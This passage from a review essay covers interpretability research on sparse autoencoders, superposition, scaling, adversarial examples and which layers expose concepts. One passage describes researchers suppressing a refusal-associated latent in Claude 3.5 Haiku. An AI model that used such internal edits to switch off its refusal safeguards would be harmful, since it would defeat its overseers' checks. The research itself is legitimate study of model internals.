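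Larger dictionaries explain more, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary size, the formula would leave about 19% unexplained. Part of the unexplained portion can be predicted from the activations, so it isn't pure noise. It could include rare features, features that are active too often to suit a sparse dictionary, and errors made by the autoencoder.

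Variance is a poor guide to how much the residue matters. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, who split concept vectors into two parts, one with only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that small part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the larger part. So when an autoencoder explains 90% of the variance, the remaining 10% could be important or matter very little.

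The effect on performance is a more direct measure, but researchers report it against different baselines. Some compare the extra loss with the loss from setting activations to zero, and others with the loss from setting them to their average, so their percentages aren't comparable. The extra loss also depends on the training objective. When Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output rather than its activations, the autoencoders caused less than 45% as much extra loss as standard ones with the same number of active latents.

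By 2025, researchers were also using related networks called transcoders, which learn to reproduce what an MLP step computes. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with 10 million latents that covered all the layers of an 18-layer model. Latents alone carried 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, and the other 39% passed through error terms, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. A model that uses the transcoder in place of the MLP steps matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because it includes these error terms. Lindsey and colleagues applied the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

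### Random directions, random networks and random starts

If a method finds convincing features where none exist, its success on a trained network is weaker evidence of real features. Three groups of researchers have tested for this by replacing something learned with something random.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared neurons with random directions in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. That layer has 768 dimensions. For each neuron or random direction, annotators saw the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most. Annotators found a common pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of ten random sentences.

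The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from the website Quora, to sentences about historical events that began with a date when it came from Wikipedia, and to people taking objects from pockets and briefcases when it came from novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common.

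This is a serious problem for any feature interpreted from its top examples alone. It is less serious for the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, who also sampled weak responses. Their procedure did not make everything look meaningful, since the neurons had a median score of 0. However, they used only one rater, who was a member of the team.

Random networks are a harder test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples. It was then given new text with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked.

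In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues. When they shuffled the weights of their small transformer, they found many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest.

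A random network still carries information about which token it received, and a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in random networks. The latents in the two kinds of network therefore differ in a way that the standard score for descriptions does not detect.

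Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of those three reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 with only three true directions. The TopK design found 99.9% of the true directions. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones.

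A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has identified the underlying features. TopK's success in the simpler case shows that packed features can be recoverable in principle, and that finding them can depend on the autoencoder's design.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. They compared ordinary autoencoders with constrained ones, including a version that kept each direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start. The constrained autoencoders did nearly as well:

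| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

I think the comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the directions had more freedom than "near random" suggests. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length to point elsewhere. In 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely but still let the weights that read the latents learn, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6.

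The results do show that a good score on these tests doesn't prove an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of autoencoders in general. They point out that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

More demanding tests separate learned from random dictionaries more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a network trained on chess moves, where the true state of the board is known. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a random network. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some information that the probes could read. In another study, Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents in GPT-2 could change which person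 the model named as the recipient of an action. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

### Splitting, absorption and disagreement between runs

Even a dictionary that passes those tests may divide the network's features incorrectly. When Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers decoded the third's examples and found that they contained ordinary text. They call this feature splitting, and suggest that a small dictionary combines similar features that a larger one separates.

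The base64 latents seem to reflect real distinctions, since they also had different effects on the next token. But splitting can also occur without a real distinction. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional data from only two true features. Over a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

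The penalty can also keep a latent inactive on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose a network stores "begins with S" and "is the word short" along directions at right angles. An accurate dictionary has a latent for each, and both are active on "short" at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. Another dictionary could leave the "begins with S" latent inactive on "short" and use one latent that points halfway between the two directions. It reconstructs "short" equally well with a total activity of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" and a latent for the word itself carried the information about its first letter.

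A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires smaller parts of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on their own. Bussmann and colleagues found that it reduced the absorption rate on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, though it explained two percentage points less of the variance.

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different latents. The difference depends on the autoencoder's size, its training objective and how the researcher measures agreement. Leask and colleagues compared two runs with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a reasonably close match in the second. But they also trained a small autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary of 49,152 latents. Combinations of about four simpler parts explained 55% of the variance in those directions, so many latents may be made of simpler parts.

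Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that latents that reappear in new runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents mostly respond to rare surface details, and as a group they occupy much the same part of activation space in each run. This suggests that different runs find the same information but divide it up differently. The result supports claims that the information is accessible, but leaves doubt about what any single unstable latent identifies.

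### What happens when researchers change a feature?

Defenders of the method rely most on interventions. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, without information about how its latents affect the model's output. If changing a latent nevertheless affects the output in a way that matches the latent's description, the match is hard to attribute to the dictionary alone.

Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution while the model read Arabic text, and its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also held latents at a high value while the model wrote, and its text matched the latents' descriptions. For instance, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 to continue and set the Arabic latent to its highest observed value.

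Interventions can also correct behaviour. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues report, a classifier was trained to predict people's professions from the activations of a small Pythia model, but the training data let it rely on gender instead. A person read descriptions of the 67 latents that most influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 latents at random left it at 24.4%.

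The result was similarly strong in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the researchers added a harmful intention to the prompt. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers didn't test broadly for side effects.

These are good cases of causal deployment, but the researchers often chose them for their clarity. Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model across 500 concepts, scoring each method from 0 to 2. Asking the model in the prompt scored 0.894, a direction computed from labelled examples scored 0.239, and autoencoder latents scored 0.165. The latents scored low partly because it was hard to choose the right one. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose, latents performed nearly as well as a standard retraining method, but still worse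 than prompting.

There is less evidence for mechanistic faithfulness. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a test in which a language model had to pick, from a few similar latents, the one that would steer a prompt in a given way. A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.446 when given examples of what activated each latent and the tokens it promoted. Adding each latent's connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355, but the predictions were still far from reliable.

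### Are there more features than dimensions?

An intervention shows that a direction matters to the network, but it doesn't show that features are packed, because interventions would work just as well on features at right angles to each other. Evidence for packing must show that there are more features than dimensions, or at least that features share neurons in the way the theory predicts.

Some of this evidence doesn't depend on autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons of a Pythia model. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated sequences of words. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations they observed. This resembles Thorpe's codes, in which a set of neurons identifies a property that no single neuron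 identifies alone. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues also note that each neuron might detect some finer property that the compound shares with other phrases.

If the one-layer transformer's 512 neurons held no more than 512 features, about six in every seven of the 3,636 remaining latents would have to be duplicates, fragments or artefacts. Splitting could in principle produce that many, as the data with two true features show. It seems unlikely to have done so here, given how specific the typical latent was and how often a similar one appeared in the second network. But this is only a plausibility argument, and nobody has a verified count of the features.

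Failures of autoencoders are not evidence against packing. Absorption occurs even when two features are at right angles, and missing most of 3,200 features is a limitation of the method. Trained language models therefore probably pack features, but we don't know how many features they pack or which directions correspond to those features.

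## Does packing explain how models scale and how they are fooled?

Researchers proposed packing to explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. If the theory is right, it should also explain facts it wasn't made for. Wider layers have less interference, which could be why language models make smaller errors as they grow. An attacker can exploit the interference that remains, so it could also explain why tiny changes to an input can make a network fail.

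### Why loss might fall as one over width

A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as the model gets larger, roughly as a power of its size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute much of this pattern to packing. They used the toy network that copies its input, but made some features appear more often than others, as some words do in real text.

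Suppose first that the network doesn't pack. It stores the d most frequent features perfectly and drops the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and there are many more features than dimensions, the loss falls as

1/d^(α−1)

With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

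Now suppose the network stores all n features along directions of length 1. Its loss then comes mainly from interference, and each squared error is proportional to a squared overlap. The squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − d)/d, the lower bound given earlier, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of features, so the average is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

which is close to 1/d when n is much larger than d. For 10,000 features, this is 0.0099 in 100 dimensions and 0.0049 in 200. Doubling the width halves it, whatever the frequencies of the features.

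The ReLU and the bias remove much of this interference, but they shouldn't change how the error scales with d. Most overlaps are about 1/√d, so a negative bias a few times that large removes most false readings. The bias also lowers the active feature's own reading by the same amount, which adds a squared error that is again proportional to 1/d.

This is an outline rather than a proof, because Liu and colleagues did not solve for the best weights. They tested it by training networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. To control packing, they changed the training rule to either shrink the feature directions, which made the network drop features, or push their lengths towards 1. With strong packing, the loss fell as 1/d to the power 1.01, 1.0 or 0.89, depending on which of three very different frequency patterns the features followed. With weak packing, only the power-law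 frequencies gave a power-law loss.

As an exception to this rule, the loss falls faster than 1/d when feature frequencies fall very steeply, with α above about 1.5. Only about d²/2 directions can all have overlaps near 1/√d, so any further features have to crowd together, and in this case the crowded features seem to determine the loss.

### The fit to language models

Liu and colleagues then examined open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the final set of weights, which turns the residual stream into token scores. They did not directly measure the intermediate layers, or features such as "is in French".

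Every token had a direction of nonzero length, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were noisy. Neither finding is surprising, because a model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't place all the tokens at right angles to each other, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d.

The loss is a more interesting test. Liu and colleagues measured it on four collections of text and fitted

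L = C/d^a + L₀

where C and a are the same for all the models, and L₀ has a separate value for each combination of model family and text collection. L₀ is needed because nobody can predict text perfectly, however wide the model. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the first term by 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

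The version without packing explains scaling poorly. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, and at that value the loss from dropping rare tokens does not fall as a power law as the layer widens. With 50,000 tokens, widening the layer from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce this loss by only about 18%.

But the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, and the number of parameters grows roughly as d^2.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited depth must add to the loss, and suggest that its contribution may fall at a similar rate because designers increase depth and width together. They also cite a different theory that predicts a loss of 1/d because many parts of a network do the same job and their independent errors average out. They think that theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.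 Still, an exponent near 1 can't by itself show that packing is the cause.

Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the final weights but don't show what drives the loss throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies. Varying width at a fixed depth would be a good start.

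### How small overlaps add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Packing could be a simple explanation for these errors.

Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and each overlaps with a target feature by about 0.03, some positively and some negatively. On an ordinary input with 50 features active at full strength, the overlaps partly cancel and shift the target's reading by about 0.2, which a modest negative bias removes.

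Suppose an attacker changes every feature by 0.01, matching the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's overlap with the target. Each change adds 0.0003 to the target's reading, and together they add 3. With random signs they would typically add about 0.03. The combined change has length 1, and changing the target feature alone by that much would move its reading by only 1. A real attacker can change only the input, so the attack works this well only if some small change to the pixels or words moves the features in this way.

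Elhage and colleagues tested whether packing makes networks easier to fool by calculating, for each feature in their toy networks, the most damaging input change of a given length. As features became rarer and the networks began to pack them, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. They also noted compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve packing.

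Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, with the probability that a feature was active ranging from 1 down to 0.1, and attacked them with changes one-tenth the length of an average input. Vulnerability again rose with packing, but it also depended on how the directions were arranged, and dipped sharply where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. This is probably because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer features to push.

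Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested the reverse, whether making networks more robust reduces packing. They trained new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. These networks packed fewer features than ordinary networks did at the same feature frequency. Average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

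The evidence from a larger network, the image classifier ResNet18, was only indirect. It came from sparse autoencoders trained on versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many latents as clean images. A weaker attack hardly changed the number.

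Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an explanation for the better reconstruction other than reduced packing. But the robust network may discard more detail, which would make its activations easier to rebuild whether or not the remaining features overlap. The extra latents are also ambiguous, because an autoencoder may describe an unusual input badly.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap causes the errors, removing it should prevent them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task to check this. Each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into d dimensions with one linear map and produces a score for each class with another. Because the correct answer depends only on these evidence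 totals, they could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

To raise the score of class b relative to class a as much as possible, an attacker should change input number i in proportion to

vᵢ·(w_b − w_a)

where vᵢ is the direction that stores the input and w_a and w_b are the directions that read the two classes. For example, let class 1 have the direction (1, 0) and class 2 the direction (0, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the product for its inputs is zero, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves them alone. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41, so the attack strongly reduces the evidence for a class that seems to have nothing to do with it.

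A standard attack, which repeatedly follows the gradient of the error, found changes close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. However, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, so it would hold even without packing. The formula predicts which inputs an attack changes, but its accuracy isn't strong evidence that packing makes the attack possible.

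The controls are better evidence. When the width equalled the number of classes, the network learned to store the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. This makes sense because the network can then read the evidence for each class separately, and an attack can change its answer only by changing which class has the most evidence.

Stevinson and colleagues also checked whether narrow networks are simply fragile. They varied the number of classes per dimension at two widths and measured the share of inputs that the network classified correctly under attack:

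| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These figures include inputs that the network got wrong before the attack, so they can be below 100% even when no attack succeeds. Accuracy falls along each row, as classes are added at the same width. Adding classes could make the task harder for other reasons, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions is far more robust than the one with eight classes in two dimensions.

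The theory also helps explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks carried over. When correlations in the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% carried over.

### The same control in image classifiers

The results for real images are less favourable. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as patches, on photographs in ten classes. They put a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores, then compared each attack's effect on the classes it wasn't aimed at with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten, so overlap shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow.

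Yet widening the layer did little to protect the network from attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2 parts in 255. With two dimensions, accuracy fell from 57.6% on clean images to 11.5% under attack. With ten dimensions, one for each class, it fell from 89.1% to 13.8%. The attacks therefore fooled the network on roughly 80% of the images it had classified correctly with two dimensions, and 85% with ten.

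Stevinson and colleagues compared these figures with accuracy on blurred and noisy images, which improved as the layer widened, and concluded that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. But the figures also show that packing the classes in the final layer isn't the main reason these networks are easy to fool. Features packed in earlier layers could still be responsible, or something else could. The researchers say that packing is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

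### Counting features with entropy

Whether robust networks pack less is hard to check outside toy models, because nobody knows the features. Bereska and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose an estimate based on a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

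F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly activity is spread across the latents. If four latents each have a share of 0.25, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of packing. In a layer of two neurons, that is 2 for the first case and about 1.3 for the second. Bereska and colleagues count anything above 1 as superposition.

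In 100 toy networks with 20 features and five neurons, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with a count taken directly from the weights. But it differs from the number of readable features because a rare feature adds little to F, even though rare features are the easiest to pack. F also ignores the angles between directions, and it depends on the autoencoder. With a weak penalty on activity, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore recommend comparing counts made with the same settings instead of treating them as literal totals.

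Some of their comparisons fit the theory well. In small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences, F never rose above the number of neurons, and when the researchers compressed the networks further, performance collapsed instead. They suggest that these tasks use most features on every input. If so, packing theory predicts this result.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the count by up to half, perhaps because each feature then needs several neurons as backup. In a network learning arithmetic with remainders, the count dropped sharply when the network went from memorising its examples to solving new ones.

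In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then the attention outputs. The count rose in the early layers, peaking at the second MLP step, then fell in the middle layers and rose again before a final drop. This pattern is more informative than the size of the peak, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text gives 5,600 effective features, or about 11 per dimension, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension.

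### Does robust training reduce packing?

If packing makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this on several kinds of image classifier. The number of features as much as doubled in tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. The effect also depended on the network's width. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

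In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, adversarial training lowered the feature count by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the late ones. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the rise in the late layers disappeared. They conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when it doesn't, though some results don't fit. With three classes, for instance, mild adversarial training often raised the count and stronger training lowered it.

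These results rule out the claim that a network always becomes more robust by packing fewer features, but they don't show that overlap is harmless. A network could gain features and still become more robust if it arranged them more safely, and the dip that Gorton and Lewis found for opposite pairs shows that arrangement matters. The number of features can also double without any overlap if it starts well below the number of neurons.

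*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a partial reconciliation. In the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, adversarial training made the network drop more features, and it tended to keep those in nearly opposite directions. In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four feature frequencies tested, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at the two lowest frequencies.

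On this account, robust training first leads the network to discard weak features. An attack can easily overwrite a weak feature, so storing it only adds error, and discarding it leaves fewer features to pack. However, the design of the second experiment made this outcome very likely. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi also chose frequencies at which the robust network was already known to drop more features.

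This explains the cases where the count falls, and it would fit the easier reconstruction of robust ResNet18 activations that Gorton and Lewis found. It doesn't explain the cases where the count rises, which Elimadi doesn't test. The toy network can only keep or drop features from a fixed list, whereas an image classifier can also form new ones. Perhaps robust training always removes fragile features, and a network with enough room replaces them with a larger number of sturdier ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single autoencoder on an ordinary network and a robust one together to see which features disappear and which are new.

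## At what depth are concepts easiest to find, and what happens to them near the output?

Researchers often look for concepts in one hidden layer at a time. Large networks have dozens of layers, and what researchers can read from them changes with depth. In image classifiers, the classes become steadily easier to read towards the output. In language models, the meaning of a text is often easier to read from an earlier layer than from the last one, but the best depth varies with the model, the property and the reading method.

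### Image classifiers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained separate linear probes at many depths of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Each probe had to predict the same classes as the network itself. The error rate was 99% for a probe on the input image, 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It rose from one probe to the next only once, by one percentage point.

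The later layers had not gained any information about the photographs. If Y is the correct class and each block sees only the output of the block before, then by a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

I(Y; h(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; h(ℓ))

Information about the class can therefore only stay the same or fall with depth, but it becomes easier to extract with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the computer file that stores it. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can readily recognize the lion only in the photograph.

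Concepts can become easier to read in deeper layers without any learning. Passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A gain with depth is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the gain in an untrained network.

These probes looked for the classes the network was trained to predict. The last step of a classifier is linear, so training pushes the final layer to make those classes linearly readable. It does not push the layer to do the same for properties outside the labels. This matters for language models because they are trained to predict the next token and not, for example, whether a film review is favourable.

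### Middle and final layers of language models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues compared layers at different depths in several kinds of language model. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that predict the next token. Mamba also predicts the next token, but it keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers used each layer's activations to represent texts in 32 English tasks, including 10 classification, 9 sentence similarity and 6 clustering tasks.

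In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average margin ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Comparing the best of many layers with the last layer exaggerates the advantage of intermediate layers. If 24 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the last layer would score highest on only about one task in 24. Averaging scores over all 32 tasks reduces the effect of chance, and these averages were also higher at intermediate layers than at the last.

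Skean and colleagues also measured how compressed each layer was. They took the matrix of dot products between a passage's token vectors, found its eigenvalues, and divided each by their sum. They then calculated the entropy of these shares, as Bereska and colleagues did for the activity of latents.

Entropy is low when the token vectors vary in few directions. Ten vectors of equal length have an entropy of zero if they all point the same way, and of ln 10, or about 2.30, if they are at right angles to one another.

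In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. Mamba's entropy changed less with depth, and BERT's stayed high across its layers.

Vision models showed a similar contrast. In four image transformers not trained to predict images piece by piece, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. A fifth, AIM, was trained autoregressively, meaning it learned to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it. Its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers, where its entropy also dipped. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training drives this pattern.

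BERT doesn't fit that conclusion well. It is not autoregressive and shows little compression, yet its intermediate layers also did better than its last layer. Middle layers can evidently have an advantage without a marked dip in entropy.

The dip may have little to do with discarding detail. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces it to the first token in the text, whose vector becomes extremely long in the middle layers. If one of the ten perpendicular vectors becomes 100 times as long as the others, the entropy falls from 2.30 to about 0.01, although the other nine have not changed. The paper proves that such long vectors must lower the entropy. The long vectors and the dip appeared together in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters.

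### Intrinsic dimension

The middle layers expand by another measure, intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activation vectors vary. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated it for each layer in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*.

The method uses distances between neighbouring points. In a cloud of points with intrinsic dimension D, the number of points within distance r grows as r^D, so r must grow by a factor of 2^(1/D) to include twice as many neighbours. That factor is 2 for points along a line, 1.41 for points on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Measuring it gives an estimate of D.

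Cheng and colleagues studied five models with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions each. They gave the models 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and other text, and recorded the vector at the last token. The intrinsic dimension of these vectors was on the order of ten, hundreds of times smaller than the width of the layers. In four of the models, its peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

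The peak seems to reflect something learned about language, since it was absent in untrained models and the dimension stayed low at every depth when the words were shuffled. Probes for grammar and meaning did poorly before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onwards. The same was true of classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments.

A layer with an intrinsic dimension of ten can store more than ten features. Suppose each text activates ten features out of 10,000. Small changes in the strengths of those ten move the activation vector in only ten directions, but other texts activate other sets of ten. The estimated intrinsic dimension is therefore closer to the number of features active at once than to the number the layer can store.

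These results are also compatible with the entropy dip. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the tokens of a single passage spread out, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how the last tokens of different passages vary. The tokens within each passage can become more alike while the passages become different from one another in more ways. A claim that language models compress text in their middle layers therefore needs to specify the measure used.

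### Is there a fixed peak?

Research from 2026 supports an advantage for layers before the last, but not a fixed best depth. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested 25 models on 13 datasets. Their results give the average gain from using the best layer in each comparison instead of the last:

| Type of model | Comparisons | Gain over the last layer (percentage points) |
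|---|---|---|
| Encoders, such as BERT | 383 | 3.0 |
| Encoders trained to compare sentences | 82 | 4.5 |
| Encoder-decoders, such as T5 | 80 | 12.4 |
| Next-token transformers | 48 | 1.6 |
| Mamba | 8 | 6.1 |

Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores also inflates these gains. To avoid this, Batra and colleagues devised a rule for choosing a layer from the geometry of its activations, without labels. On the encoders, this rule gained 1.2 of the possible 3.0 points, so chance can't explain the whole advantage.

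The small gain for next-token transformers may not contradict Skean and colleagues, because the tests were quite different. Batra and colleagues tried only four small models of this type, and only on multiple-choice questions. Choosing an answer is more like predicting a token than sorting or comparing texts is, so the last layer should do relatively well.

The best layer depends as much on how researchers combine the token vectors as on the model. When Batra and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens, the best layer was early in 61.1% of runs. When they used only the summary token that BERT and similar models place at the start of the text, the best layer was late in 66.8% of runs. The average includes evidence from individual words from the start, but that evidence builds up in the summary token over many layers.

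Some studies find more than one range of layers where concepts are easy to find. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the top. The best layers were usually in the middle to late part of the model. Where performance fell, information about the particular words was also hardest to recover, so losing that information did not make the meaning easier to read.

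Other papers find that concepts are easiest to find in one broad range of layers, though some models are exceptions. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compares 16 language models in a system that retrieves documents to help answer questions. For most of them, the activations were most useful in the middle to upper-middle layers, whatever their size. The two models that peaked unusually early were the smallest, with 90 million parameters, and a much larger one with 32 billion.

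A single layer may also miss useful information. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reports that the amount of information about a task rises and falls across the layers, and that no one layer holds all of it in a usable form. Its method, which picks a few layers that complement one another, did better on text, images and speech than standard methods. It also did better than averaging layers.

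*InnerThoughts* describes a small network that reads the last token's vector from every layer and predicts the answer to a multiple-choice question. On hard benchmarks, its predictions were considerably more accurate than the language model's own answers. Part of that gain may come from the small network's training on similar questions, which did not inform the language model's own answers.

### Meaning shared between languages

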